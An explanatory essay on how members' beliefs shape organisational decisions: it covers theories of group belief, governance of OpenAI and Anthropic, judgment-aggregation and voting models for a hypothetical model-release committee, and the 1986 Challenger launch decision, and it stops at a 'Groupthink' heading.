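# How the beliefs of an organisation's members shape what the organisation does, in AI labs and safety organisations

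## What it means for an organisation to believe something and act on it

People commonly explain what companies, courts and governments do by what those bodies believe, but an organisation's beliefs can differ from its members'. A company can take a risk that most of its staff would decide against. Staff who have no vote on a decision can sometimes get it reversed. In November 2023 the board of OpenAI dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman. Employees signed a letter threatening to leave, investors also applied pressure, and Altman was back four days later (Stokel-Walker, *Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?*, 2026).

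How members' beliefs affect an organisation's conduct matters particularly for frontier labs and safety organisations. A frontier lab is a company that trains the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. A safety organisation is a research, funding or advocacy group that aims to reduce the risks from advanced AI. Knowing whom such an organisation employs helps an outsider predict what it will do if the staff's beliefs guide its decisions, but helps much less if funding and competition do.

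### Three senses of group belief

On the simplest account, the summative view, a group believes something if and only if all or most of its members believe it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collective Intentionality* attributes this view to the philosopher Anthony Quinton and sets out the usual objections. Suppose every member of a philosophy department privately thinks that eating meat is immoral, but each keeps quiet for fear of the others' reaction. Few people would say that the department holds that view. Requiring members to know of one another's belief does not fully solve the problem. A company might have a dress code committee and a telephone committee with the same members, who all think spandex is unsuitable for the office and know that the others agree, but only the dress code committee would have a view on spandex.

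The summative view is still a good account of what a staff survey measures. In *Three kinds of collective attitudes*, the philosopher Christian List calls the result an aggregate attitude. He points out that it depends on the rule for combining opinions (a majority, a median, an average) and need not guide anyone's action.

Margaret Gilbert's 1987 article *Modelling collective belief* proposed a different account, in which a group believes something when its members jointly commit to believing it "as a body". Each member openly expresses willingness to take part if the others do, and once all have done so, no one can cancel the commitment alone. The members need not personally believe it, but they are obliged not to contradict it flatly when speaking as members, so a dissenter has to begin with something like "I personally believe". The group therefore also influences its members, because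 private doubts are heard less. Andersen (2017) examines whether collective beliefs of this kind can slow change in science.

Gilbert's account fits a reading group or a small committee better than a large firm. The philosopher Raimo Tuomela objected that IBM can have a belief about its profits even if no assembly-line worker has expressed willingness to join in it. One possible reply is that the directors are jointly committed to the belief, and that by convention the board's belief counts as the company's. In Tuomela's own account, a group's beliefs depend on its "operative members", the people whose positions let them settle the group's view.

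A second objection concerns lying. In a lightly fictionalised case from Oxford University Press' *Group belief*, every director of the tobacco company Philip Morris believes that smoking is dangerous, but the board adopts the official position that it is not. If joint acceptance were enough for belief, the company would believe its own advertisements and so could not be lying. Dunn explains in *The Epistemology of Groups* that the philosopher Jennifer Lackey therefore also requires a significant percentage of the operative members to believe the claim, on grounds that do not seriously conflict. The objection also affects how to read what labs publish. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, from November 2026, opens with "Our core belief" and is signed by Altman, his co-founder Greg Brockman and OpenAI itself. Readers cannot tell from those signatures how many employees share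 the belief.

List and Philip Pettit developed the third account, which starts from how a group decides. Some groups are organised well enough to count as agents, in that they represent the world, have goals and can act on both. Such a group's beliefs are the internal states that guide its actions, and boards and committees typically produce them. The resulting group position is what the organisation officially holds and acts on, and it can differ from majority opinion. Majority votes on connected questions can produce inconsistent judgments (the discursive dilemma), so to stay consistent a group must sometimes overrule its own majority on one of the questions. A group can also hold a position on a matter that most members have never considered. List gives the example of a state acting on what its intelligence services know.

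Lackey raises the lying objection here too, because a group could change its voting rule until it got the belief it wanted. Dunn answers that a charter can fix the rule in advance, and that the inputs to the rule are the members' real beliefs, which nobody can adjust at will. This seems right, though Dunn's answer works only for groups that cannot easily rewrite their charters.

The three senses can give different answers in a single admissions decision. In another case from Oxford University Press, a philosophy department agrees that Jane Smith is the best-qualified applicant and argues for her to the university's administrators. No member thinks she is the best, but they all think she is the one the administrators are most likely to approve. So the department believes that Jane is the best in Gilbert's sense but not in the summative sense. We can extend the case by supposing that the department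 has three members and that its written rules award the place by averaging the scores they filed before the meeting. Two members gave Ahmed 8 and Carlos 7; the third gave Ahmed 2 and Carlos 9; all three gave Jane 5. Carlos averages 7.7, Ahmed 6 and Jane 5. Most members favour Ahmed, the department's agreed view is that Jane is best, and Carlos gets the offer.

### Who decides in labs and safety organisations

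Knowing who holds decision rights, the formal authority to make a given choice for an organisation, helps explain what the organisation does. In frontier labs, few people hold these rights.

Since October 2025, OpenAI's commercial business has been a public benefit corporation, a type of company whose directors must weigh other interests alongside those of shareholders. The non-profit OpenAI Foundation owns 26% of the company and can appoint and remove all its directors. According to Stokel-Walker, the chief executive or a delegate decides whether a new model is safe enough to release, after an internal Safety Advisory Group has assessed the risks. The foundation's Safety and Security Committee can halt a release even when the model meets the company's safety thresholds. Many of the foundation's directors also sit on the company's board, and Ellen Aprill, a tax law scholar, worries that the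 prospect of profit may sway them.

Anthropic, which became a publicly traded company on 19 November 2026, divides control between its Long-Term Benefit Trust and its seven co-founders. The trust, designed for five trustees with no financial stake, elects and removes four of the seven directors. The co-founders jointly hold a single share that carries 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, including the election of the other three directors. Each continuing founder has one vote on how to use that share, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* reports that the trust has no direct power to dismiss the chief executive, Dario Amodei, and that other employees receive a class of share that votes only on limited matters. The board has a safety and risk committee with two members, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*. It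 is less clear who makes the final decision on releasing a powerful but possibly dangerous model. Kevin Frazier, who directs a university programme on AI law, told Stokel-Walker that he had not seen any explicit requirement to defer to the board.

Google DeepMind is part of Alphabet, so its largest decisions rest with the executives and directors of a much bigger business.

Safety organisations are usually small non-profits. A board typically appoints an executive director, who sets the programme and hires the staff. In a grant-making body, the leadership and the main donors decide what to fund. Many research and advocacy groups depend on grants, so funders have considerable influence over them even without holding any decision right. Gilbert's picture of people openly committing to a shared view is much more realistic for an organisation with a dozen or so staff than for a company of thousands.

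### Routes from a member's belief to the organisation's action

A member's belief can affect what the organisation does in at least six ways.

- Holding a decision right. If Altman believes that a model is safe enough, his belief can settle the matter unless the committee intervenes.
- Supplying or withholding information. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group does not make the final decision, but the chief executive decides with its assessment in hand. People may also shade what they report. List describes how, in a vote among three options, supporters of the weakest may back their second choice to keep out the one they like least.
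- Persuading. A member without authority changes the mind of someone who has it. This route is hard to trace afterwards, because the person persuaded then acts on a belief of their own.
- Refusing work. A group can act only through its members, and Pettit (2023), in *Five elements of group agency*, makes their intentional, though not always voluntary, acquiescence a condition of group agency. Refusal has most force when the people refusing are difficult to replace.
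- Threatening to leave. The threat imposes a possible cost on the organisation, and its weight depends on how many people make it and how scarce their skills are.
- Changing who joins. Hiring and appointments alter which beliefs are present when later decisions come up. In September 2026, for instance, the OpenAI Foundation appointed the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano to its board.

Staff can change what an organisation does by refusing work or threatening to leave, even if its leaders remain unconvinced. A change of course after a staff revolt is therefore weak evidence that any of the leaders have changed their minds.

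### Rival causes

Competition between firms can also explain what an organisation does, apart from its members' beliefs. A lab's leaders may release a model even though they think it wiser to wait, because a rival would otherwise take the customers.

The need for money and computing power is a closely related cause, as OpenAI's history shows. OpenAI began as a non-profit in 2015 and created a for-profit subsidiary in 2019 to raise the money its models required. Microsoft's investment grew from $1 billion to more than $13 billion by 2024. Late that year investors put in a further $6.6 billion on terms that would turn the money into debt unless OpenAI converted to a more conventional for-profit company, as Mint's *OpenAI has deleted the word ‘safely' from its mission* describes. Those terms would have given almost any board a strong reason to restructure, whatever its members thought about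 non-profit control. But OpenAI's leaders had accepted the terms, and their beliefs may have influenced that earlier decision.

Law also shaped this episode. OpenAI restructured under an agreement with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, and its memorandum with California explicitly authorised the safety committee to halt a release. If the committee uses that authority, both its members' judgment and the legal agreement will help explain the decision.

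Members of an organisation can also act on what their role requires rather than on what they personally believe. In an example from The Philosophers' Magazine's *when do groups know*, jurors have heard hearsay evidence against a defendant that they may not take into account. The jury considers only the admissible evidence and concludes that the defendant is innocent, though no juror believes it. A company lawyer or a safety evaluator may likewise give the answer that their position requires. With routines such as a launch calendar or a standard checklist, an organisation can even carry out a decision without anyone considering it afresh.

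Roles and routines are hard to separate from belief as explanations of what an organisation does, because somebody designed them with beliefs of their own. Anthropic's founders had all worked at OpenAI, and they structured their company so that it could develop AI without cutting corners for profit, according to TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes*. If a trustee of the company's trust one day does what its rules require, the founders' earlier beliefs will have had some effect, even if nobody then at the company shares them.

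### The counterfactual test

To help separate the effect of members' beliefs from other causes of an organisation's action, we can ask whether the organisation would have acted differently if its members had believed otherwise and all else had been the same. Suppose a lab would have released a model on the same day even if its whole staff had thought the release reckless. Then the staff's confidence in the model did not make the difference.

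How members' beliefs affect what an organisation does depends on which members and which beliefs are involved. A chief executive's change of mind may be decisive when the same change among a thousand engineers would have no effect. The particular belief matters because, on List and Pettit's account, a group's position on one question depends on its members' judgments about several connected questions. For example, even if all of a lab's staff came to believe a model was dangerous, the lab might still release it because they also believed a rival's model would be worse. Changing that second belief could stop the release.

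Sometimes two causes would each have been enough to produce a decision. If a board would have restructured for the money alone, and also from conviction alone, then removing either motive would not have changed the outcome. So finding that an organisation would have acted the same way without a belief shows that the belief was not necessary, but not that it played no part.

Even a well-specified question is hard to answer, mainly because beliefs and interests often favour the same action. The OpenAI employees who wanted Altman back held valuable equity in a company valued at more than $80 billion, and TIME reports that his dismissal seemed likely to destroy much of that value. Loyalty, conviction and financial interest would all have led them to put pressure on the board. Anthropic's filing describes a culture in which capability and safety are "mutually reinforcing", according to The Straits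 Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*. For anyone who believes this, building a stronger model serves both the mission and revenue, so most everyday decisions will not reveal which counted for more. OpenAI likewise gives its core belief as a reason to keep building AI, which its investors also want, but it gives the same belief as a reason to limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people.

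Decisions that require a sacrifice from the organisation are more informative about its beliefs. Anthropic has warned investors that its structure may lead to choices that conflict with their financial interests, and its leaders have pledged 80% of their equity to charity. The pledge makes personal enrichment a less plausible explanation of what the leaders do, but the company's need for capital could still explain it. Writing the warning required little sacrifice, and an actual decision to give up revenue would be much better evidence.

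The other difficulty is that beliefs and outside pressures respond to the same events. A serious accident involving a model would alarm a lab's employees, bring in regulators and worry customers. If the lab then slowed down, the staff's alarm would appear to explain the slowdown even if regulators had caused all of it. Evidence of what members believed before the event helps somewhat. So does comparing labs that face similar pressures but have different staff, although such labs always differ in other ways too. OpenAI and Anthropic, for example, also differ in their owners and legal structure.

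## How a committee's separate judgments become one decision

A committee that holds a decision right has to combine its members' judgments into one position, and the method it uses can determine the outcome even if nobody's beliefs change. Suppose a committee at a frontier lab must decide whether to release a new model. Under its charter, it must hold the model back if and only if the model has a dangerous capability (P) and the safeguards would fail (Q). If either condition is false, the committee can release the model.

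### The discursive dilemma

The committee has three members. A believes that the model has a dangerous capability and that the safeguards will fail, and so wants to hold the model back. B believes that the model has a dangerous capability but trusts the safeguards. C expects the safeguards to fail but thinks the model has no dangerous capability. B and C therefore want to release it.

| | P: dangerous capability? | Q: safeguards would fail? | Hold back? |
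|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| B | Yes | No | No |
| C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Every member has applied the charter correctly. Yet if the committee takes a majority vote on each question, it accepts both conditions for holding the model back and then votes to release it. The legal scholars Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager described this pattern, known as the discursive dilemma, in a court of three judges. Majorities found that a contract forbade an action and that the defendant had done it, but only one judge thought the defendant liable. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief Merging and Judgment Aggregation*, the mathematician Poisson seems to have noticed a similar problem as early as 1837.

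The committee can avoid contradicting itself by voting on only part of the question. In premise-based voting, members vote on P and on Q, and the charter then determines the decision. Both pass by two votes to one, so the committee holds the model back. In conclusion-based voting, each member works out privately whether to release the model, and the committee votes only on that. With the same individual beliefs, the committee then releases the model by two votes to one.

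The procedure also affects which beliefs can change the decision. Suppose B stopped believing that the capability was dangerous. Under premise-based voting, that premise would lose its majority and the committee would release the model. Under conclusion-based voting, the decision would stay the same, because B already wanted to release it.

Premise-based voting gives the committee a consistent set of reasons, which is useful to a body that must justify its decisions to a regulator or to its own staff. But it can commit the group to something most members oppose or, with three or more conditions, something every member opposes. List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating sets of judgments*, give the example of three workers deciding whether to forgo a pay rise to buy a safety device. Majorities agree that the danger is serious, that the device would work and that the loss of pay is bearable, but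 each worker rejects a different one of these claims and so votes against the sacrifice. Conclusion-based voting avoids this problem, but it leaves the group without an agreed reason. In the lab committee, for example, no majority thinks the model harmless and no majority trusts the safeguards.

With this charter, premise-based voting is the more cautious procedure. Anyone who votes to hold the model back must accept both P and Q, so a majority for holding back guarantees a majority for each condition, but each condition can have a majority without a majority for holding back. If the charter instead required the committee to hold the model back when *either* condition was true, premise-based voting would be the less cautious procedure. Suppose B and C keep their views and A comes to reject both conditions. B and C would each want to hold the model back, but P and Q would have only one supporter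 each, so the committee would release the model under premise-based voting. Someone who wants a cautious committee therefore has to check the charter's wording before recommending a procedure.

The dilemma arises only when members disagree in a fairly particular way. If three members judged each condition independently, with yes and no equally likely, it would arise in 6 of the 64 possible combinations of answers, or about 9% of the time. Members who mostly agree would face it less often.

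### List and Pettit's impossibility theorem

List and Pettit proved that no voting rule can meet all of the following conditions when a group of two or more people judges P, Q and "P and Q".

- Universal domain: the rule works for any combination of views the members might hold, as long as each member's own views are rational.
- Anonymity: only the number of people holding each view counts, and it makes no difference who they are.
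- Systematicity: the group's view on a proposition depends only on the members' views on that same proposition, and in the same way for every proposition.
- Collective rationality: the group takes a view on every proposition, never accepts both a proposition and its negation, and accepts whatever follows from what it has already accepted.

The lab committee shows why. P, Q and "not both P and Q" each have two supporters. Under anonymity and systematicity, the rule can depend only on the number of supporters, so it has to treat all three propositions alike. If the committee accepts all three, it contradicts itself. If it rejects all three, it must accept "both P and Q", since it has to take a view. But that implies P, which it has just rejected. The same argument works for larger committees with an odd number of members, because we can add people in pairs, one who accepts both P and Q and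 one who rejects both, and the three counts stay equal. With an even number, a tie on "both P and Q" leads to a similar contradiction.

The theorem therefore covers far more than simple majority voting. Requiring two-thirds support for every proposition would not help, and neither would giving senior members extra votes. List (2009) reports in *The theory of judgment aggregation* that when Marc Pauly and Martin van Hees later dropped anonymity and kept the other conditions, the only rules left were dictatorships, in which one fixed member's judgments always become the group's.

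Real committees reach consistent positions, so they must give up at least one of the conditions. List and Pettit describe six ways to do this.

A group can give up universal domain if its members' views converge enough. The members don't have to agree, as long as they can be lined up so that, on every proposition, everyone who says yes is on one side of everyone who says no. If C came to reject both P and Q, the order A, B, C would run from most to least worried, and the majority's views would match those of B, the member in the middle. The original committee faces the dilemma because B and C are worried about different things.

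Giving up anonymity means handing the decision to one person or a few. List and Pettit note that company directors implicitly have this authority, though shareholders may revolt. OpenAI likewise leaves release decisions to the chief executive or a delegate. One person can decide consistently, but the decision then reflects the other members' beliefs only as far as that person takes them into account.

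Premise-based voting gives up systematicity, since it treats the premises differently from the decision that depends on them. It is probably the most attractive option for a committee with a written charter. However, members may disagree about which questions are the premises. An engineer who is confident that the model is fine to release might infer that the safeguards work, and would not accept that the committee should settle the safeguards question first.

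A committee can also leave some questions open by acting only on propositions that a supermajority supports. With three propositions, requiring more than two-thirds support guarantees that the committee's judgments are consistent. In a committee of three, this means unanimity, so the lab committee would have no position on P, Q or the release. The outcome would then depend on the default. If the launch went ahead unless the committee objected, two members' belief that the safeguards would fail would have no effect.

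The two remaining options are to tolerate contradictions and to refuse to draw the conclusions that follow from what the group has accepted. List and Pettit consider both unattractive, because it is hard to see how such judgments could guide action.

### Whether the majority is right

A consistent committee can still be wrong. The best-known result on the accuracy of majorities, the Marquis de Condorcet's jury theorem of 1785, applies to a question with two possible answers, one of them correct. If the members judge independently and each has the same probability of being right, above one half, then the probability that the majority is right rises as the group grows and approaches certainty.

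Suppose the lab committee has 11 members and votes only on P. Each member is right with probability 0.6. The majority is right if at least six members are, so we add the probabilities of exactly 6, 7, 8, 9, 10 and 11 correct votes. The probability of exactly *k* is C(11, *k*) × 0.6^*k* × 0.4^(11−*k*), where C(11, *k*) is the number of ways of choosing *k* members out of 11. The majority therefore has a 75.3% chance of being right, compared with 60% for any one member. With 101 members, its chance would be about 98%.

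If each member is right with probability 0.4, the same calculation gives a 24.7% chance that the majority is right, and enlarging the committee lowers that chance. Members could be wrong this often if the lab's tests failed to bring out a hidden ability and most members relied on those tests.

Unequal ability also weakens the case for large committees. An expert who is right 80% of the time does better alone than in a majority vote with two colleagues who are each right 60% of the time, because the vote is right about 74% of the time. This is a reasonable argument for letting one well-informed person decide, provided that the lab can tell who that is.

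We can also use Condorcet's assumptions to compare the two voting procedures. Suppose each of the 11 members judges P and Q separately and is right about each with probability 0.6, and the errors are independent. The committee then holds the model back with the following probabilities.

| What is true | Premise-based voting | Conclusion-based voting |
|---|---|---|
| Both P and Q (it should hold back) | 57% | 17% |
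| Only one of them (it should release) | 19% | 3% |
| Neither (it should release) | 6% | Less than 1% |

Conclusion-based voting misses most dangerous cases because a member has to be right about both questions to vote to hold the model back, and only 36% of members will be. Premise-based voting catches many more but also causes more needless delays. If releasing a dangerous model is much worse than delaying a safe one, the committee should probably prefer premise-based voting here.

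### Shared information and copying

The independence assumption is the least realistic part of Condorcet's theorem. A secret ballot stops members from influencing one another's votes, but it does not make their errors independent. Members usually share evidence, concepts and methods, and any of these can lead many of them to the same mistake (*Jury Theorems*, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2021).

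Suppose all 11 members rely on one evaluation report, which is sound two times out of three. Each member is right 80% of the time when the report is sound and 20% of the time when it is misleading, or 60% overall. The majority is then right only about 66% of the time, compared with 75% if the members judged independently, and adding members cannot raise this above two-thirds. A second evaluation by a different team might well help more than doubling the size of the committee would.

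The members may well be independent once we take the report as given, but the theorem also assumes that they are competent, and members who rely on a misleading report are wrong more often than right. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes this as a fundamental tension between independence and competence.

Copying has a similar effect. In one type of model, each of the other members copies an opinion leader with some probability. If the leader is right 60% of the time, and ten other members each copy the leader half the time and otherwise judge independently with 60% accuracy, the majority is right 61.5% of the time. The ten extra people add almost nothing to the leader's accuracy. An outsider who saw a nine-to-two vote would probably overestimate the evidence behind it.

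Discussion before a vote can improve each member's judgment by letting members learn what the others know. It also makes their judgments more alike. The improvement depends on members having different information and sharing it, and experiments on unshared information suggest that they often fail to share it.

### Averaging and influence

Members often think of risk as a matter of degree and adjust their estimates as they talk. The statistician Morris DeGroot (1974) proposed a simple model of how a group can reach a consensus this way. In each round, every member replaces their estimate with a weighted average of everyone's current estimates, and the weights stay the same from round to round.

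Suppose the committee has a leader and two colleagues. The leader initially puts the risk of serious harm at 5%, and both colleagues put it at 40%. The leader gives a weight of 0.8 to his own estimate and 0.1 to each colleague's. Each colleague gives a weight of 0.5 to the leader's estimate and 0.5 to his own.

After one round, the leader's estimate is 0.8 × 5 + 0.1 × 40 + 0.1 × 40 = 12%, and each colleague's is 0.5 × 5 + 0.5 × 40 = 22.5%. After two rounds, the leader is at 14.1% and the colleagues are at 17.25%. The gap shrinks to 30% of its previous size each round, and all three estimates converge on 15%, compared with a plain average of about 28% for the starting estimates.

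Wolitzky (2022), in *The DeGroot Learning Model*, shows how to find the final figure without following every round. The consensus is a weighted average of the starting estimates, and the weights measure each member's long-run influence. Call the leader's influence L and each colleague's C. Applying these weights to the estimates after one round must give the same consensus as applying them to the starting estimates. The leader's starting estimate makes up 0.8 of his own next estimate and 0.5 of each colleague's, so

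L = 0.8L + 0.5C + 0.5C.

Each colleague's starting estimate makes up 0.1 of the leader's next estimate and 0.5 of his own, so

C = 0.1L + 0.5C.

From the second equation, C is one-fifth of L. The three influences must add up to 1, so L is 5/7 and each C is 1/7. The consensus is therefore (5/7 × 5) + (1/7 × 40) + (1/7 × 40) = 15%.

The leader has five times a colleague's influence because each colleague gives him five times the weight he gives each of them. If he ignored his colleagues, the group would settle at his original 5%. Members have equal influence only if the weights each person receives, including the weight they give themselves, add up to 1. Here the leader receives 1.8 and each colleague 0.6.

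Suppose the committee's policy is to hold a model back if the estimated risk is above 20%. A majority would vote to hold it back before any discussion, and again after one round. After two rounds, all three members would vote to release it, though they would have learned nothing about the model except what the others think. In the summative sense, the group believes that the risk is about 15%, but most of that belief comes from one person.

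The leader's influence may be justified. If the members' errors are independent and unbiased, weights of 5/7, 1/7 and 1/7 are ideal when the leader's estimate has one-fifth of the variance of each colleague's. But if all three estimates are equally good, the consensus is slightly less precise than a plain average of two of them.

Adding members does not solve this problem. If the leader spread the same total weight of 0.2 over a hundred colleagues, and each of them still put 0.5 on him, his influence would remain 5/7. Golub and Jackson proved in *Naïve Learning in Social Networks and the Wisdom of Crowds* that repeated averaging brings a large group to the truth only if its most influential member's influence shrinks towards zero as the group grows.

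DeGroot's model is a rough description of how people learn. Its members keep averaging their opinions as if each round brought new evidence, although they are hearing the same information again. The model also predicts that a group will reach consensus if all its members influence one another, directly or through others, and at least one of them gives some weight to their own view. Wolitzky mentions a variant in which people ignore opinions too far from their own. With a cut-off of 30 percentage points, the leader and his colleagues would never move towards each other, and the committee would need a vote or an authority to decide.

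### Interests, agendas and misreported views

All of these models include members' judgments but not their interests. A member who owns shares in the lab may be slower to see a risk, and if all the members own shares, they will probably err in the same direction. Competition with other labs may also sway members' votes, whatever they think about P and Q.

Cases that look like the discursive dilemma may therefore have another explanation. If a committee accepted both P and Q and the lab released the model anyway, commercial pressure would be a simpler and probably more likely explanation. The individual votes would help to distinguish the two. In a true dilemma, nobody who accepts both conditions votes for release. If a member who accepts both does vote for release, something other than the charter influenced that vote.

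The agenda is also fixed in these models, though somebody has to choose the questions, define "dangerous" and decide when to call a vote. The order of the questions can matter too. Suppose the original three-member committee votes on one question at a time and treats each earlier decision as binding. If it votes on P and Q first, it must hold the model back. If it votes on the release first, it decides to release. If it then accepts P, it must record that the safeguards would work, which two of its three members do not believe. If it accepts Q next instead, it must record that the model has no dangerous capability. A chair who controls the order can therefore influence both the decision and the official finding, and later committees may rely on that finding when they assess the next model.

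Finally, members may misreport their beliefs. Under premise-based voting, B can get the model released by voting no on P, even though B believes the capability is dangerous. C can do the same by voting no on Q. If members care only about the outcome, premise-based voting may therefore release the model, just as conclusion-based voting would. Its advantage in catching dangerous cases depends on members answering each question honestly. Under conclusion-based voting, B has no reason to misreport, because an honest vote already favours release.

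Social pressure can have a similar effect without any calculation. A colleague who still privately puts the risk at 40% may say 15% because the leader does. Publicly stating a view one doesn't hold because of social pressure is called preference falsification, and it may also have occurred during OpenAI's crisis of November 2023. The committee's minutes would look the same as if the leader had persuaded the colleague, but the colleague might go back to saying 40% once the leader had left.

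## The Challenger launch of 1986

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven. A joint in the right booster rocket had failed and let hot gas escape. The night before, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which built the boosters, had advised NASA not to launch in such cold weather.

The people at NASA who made the final decision to launch Challenger never heard what the engineers believed, whereas every member's judgment in the constructed committee reached the vote. Much of the evidence comes from testimony to the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, often called the Rogers Commission after its chairman, William Rogers, which began questioning the main participants within weeks of the accident.

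### How NASA came to accept damaged seals

Each booster was a stack of steel segments. Two rubber O-rings sealed each "field joint" between segments. The secondary ring backed up the primary ring, and putty shielded both from the heat. A similar joint attached the nozzle. Neither Thiokol nor NASA expected hot gas to touch the rings, but the Commission traced a long series of warnings.

| When | What engineers found | How managers responded |
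|---|---|---|
| 1977, pressure test | The joint opened under pressure instead of closing | Thiokol doubted that this would cause significant problems |
| November 1981, second flight | Hot gas had eroded a primary ring by 0.053 inches | Nobody reported it at the next top-level flight review |
| February 1984 | Erosion in a field joint and a nozzle joint | Thiokol calculated a maximum erosion of 0.090 inches, and a ring missing 0.095 inches had sealed in the laboratory |
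| January 1985, at 53°F | Hot gas had passed the primary rings in two field joints | Thiokol called the condition "not desirable but acceptable" |
| April 1985 | A primary ring in a nozzle joint had lost 0.171 inches and never sealed | NASA's booster manager imposed a formal constraint on launches, then waived it for every later flight |

NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, which managed the boosters, reclassified the joint as a single point of failure in December 1982 because the secondary ring might not seal once the joint had opened. But managers at Marshall and Thiokol kept treating the secondary ring as a working backup in all but the worst cases.

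A safety check caused some of the damage. Technicians tested the seals before a flight by forcing air into the joint, which could blow holes in the putty that then let hot gas reach the rings. Only one field joint had shown damage in the first nine flights, but after Marshall raised the test pressure, more than half of all missions showed damage. Both organisations knew of the connection and kept the higher pressure because, at lower pressures, the putty could hide a ring that was not sealing.

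Some engineers never accepted the joint's design. Leon Ray at Marshall reported in 1977 that leaving it unchanged was unacceptable. In July 1985 Roger Boisjoly, an engineer at Thiokol, warned Robert Lund, its vice president of engineering, that a field joint could fail and cost lives. Thiokol then set up a team to find a solution, but flights continued in the meantime. In October Boisjoly's colleague Robert Ebeling wrote "HELP!" at the start of a report on the team's delays.

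In December Thiokol asked Marshall to close the problem in its tracking system, though nobody had yet fixed the joint. Brian Russell, the Thiokol engineer who drafted the request, told the Commission he did so because he was asked to. Marshall's staff recorded the problem as closed on 23 January, five days before the launch. Lawrence Mulloy, the booster manager who had waived the constraint, testified that this was an error.

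### The eve of the launch

On 27 January, forecasters expected about 26°F at launch time. On the coldest previous launch, the rings had been at 53°F. Thiokol's engineers asked for a discussion, and that evening 34 people joined a teleconference between Thiokol's plant in Utah, Marshall, and the Kennedy Space Center in Florida.

The engineers argued that cold rubber is harder and slower to seal. They pointed to the flight at 53°F, on which gas had blackened the grease behind a primary ring over a 110-degree arc. In Thiokol's bench tests, a ring at 50°F had failed to regain contact with the metal within ten minutes. Lund recommended waiting until the rings reached 53°F.

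Participants on the call objected that gas had also got past a primary ring on a flight at 75°F, so temperature might not be the cause. Boisjoly replied that the colder flight had much worse damage, but he could not quantify his concern when they asked him to.

Better evidence was available that night, but the participants compared only the flights with damaged seals, which showed no clear pattern with temperature. The Commission later included the undamaged flights and found damage on all four launches at 63°F or below, compared with three of the 20 at 66°F or above. If temperature made no difference, the chance that the four coldest flights would all be among the seven damaged ones is 35 in 10,626, or about 1 in 300. This figure somewhat overstates the evidence, because the cut-off was chosen after seeing the results. It also counts only field joints, and nozzle joints had often suffered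 damage in warm weather. Even so, the full comparison would have been a much stronger answer than the one Boisjoly could give.

George Hardy, a senior engineering manager at Marshall, said he was "appalled" by Thiokol's recommendation, but added that he would not launch against it. Mulloy also challenged it. Joe Kilminster, who ran Thiokol's booster programme, still declined to recommend a launch. Thiokol could then have stopped the launch by keeping to its position.

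Kilminster then asked for five minutes off the line, which became about thirty. Boisjoly and his colleague Arnold Thompson argued their case again with photographs and a sketch, and stopped when they felt nobody was listening. Jerald Mason, the senior executive present, said a management decision was necessary and asked Lund to "take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat". Four managers then made the decision without polling the engineers. They did have a technical argument, which was that rings had sealed in tests with 0.125 inches cut out, more than twice the worst erosion found in a field joint.

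Thiokol came back on the line and recommended launching. Stanley Reinartz, who managed Marshall's shuttle projects, asked if anyone disagreed, and nobody spoke.

Lund later testified that Thiokol normally had to prove it was ready to fly, but that evening it was trying to prove that the motor would not work, and it could not do so. The same inconclusive evidence would have delayed the launch under the usual rule. Lund could therefore change his recommendation without becoming more confident in the seals.

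### What reached the top of NASA

Two officials above Marshall had authority over the launch: Arnold Aldrich, who managed the shuttle programme, and his superior, Jesse Moore. Reinartz told the Commission that he decided not to pass the dispute up to them. He and Mulloy phoned Aldrich at about 11:30 that night to discuss the ships that would recover the boosters, but did not mention the argument about the seals. Mulloy said he had not raised it because the issue had been resolved at his level and no formal launch criterion covered joint temperature.

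William Lucas, Marshall's director, heard about Thiokol's objections at 5 a.m., but he was outside the chain of command for the launch and understood that Thiokol and Marshall now agreed. Aldrich, Moore, the launch director and the head of the Kennedy Space Center all testified that they had not known of them. The Commission thought it highly unlikely that the decision-makers would have launched if they had known all the facts. If so, different beliefs among a few senior officials could have prevented the disaster, even though the beliefs of the engineers in Utah did not.

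Information had been getting lost on its way up for at least a year. In February 1985 an 18-page analysis that mentioned the effect of cold had been cut to a single chart, with no mention of temperature, by the time it reached the top-level review. But in August 1985 managers from Thiokol and Marshall gave headquarters officials a full history of the damage and concluded that it was safe to keep flying. The Commission judged that this briefing should have led NASA to act before the next flight. The main things the top officials did not know were the danger from cold and how strongly some engineers disagreed.

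Direct access to a decision-maker did not always help either. On the morning of the launch, Rockwell, which built the orbiter, told Aldrich it could not assure him that flying was safe with so much ice on the launch pad. Rocco Petrone, the president of Rockwell's space transportation division, regarded this as advice against launching. NASA's managers did not, partly because Rockwell had not used its usual term, "no-go". The Commission agreed that Rockwell's advice had been ambiguous, though the ice did not cause the accident.

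### Did the managers knowingly gamble?

One explanation is that managers knew the launch was dangerous and went ahead to keep to schedule. They were certainly under pressure. According to the Commission, NASA planned to reach 24 flights a year by 1990, although nine flights in 1985 had already strained its resources. Mulloy acknowledged that he might have asked whether Thiokol wanted him to wait until April. Thiokol also had a contract to protect, and Boisjoly had warned in July 1985 that NASA might give it to a competitor. The Commission concluded that Thiokol's managers had reversed their position "to accommodate a major customer".

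But managers can respond to pressure without believing they are taking a serious risk. Anyone who expected the joint to fail had little reason to launch, since losing a shuttle would disrupt the schedule far more than a delay would. Hardy's refusal to overrule Thiokol also suggests that he did not want to launch regardless of the risk, though it put the responsibility on the contractor.

The sociologist Diane Vaughan began *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) as a study of misconduct. According to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*, she initially thought the managers had been "amoral" and "calculating". She changed her mind after reading the original documents, and decided that the Commission had misunderstood NASA's technical language and therefore its decisions.

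The managers' testimony is weak evidence of what they believed, because they had obvious reasons to deny expecting a disaster. According to *Power to Explore*, a history of Marshall, the Commission's view was that managers had known, or should have known, that the joints were hazardous. The evidence that they should have known is much stronger than the evidence that they gambled deliberately.

### Groupthink

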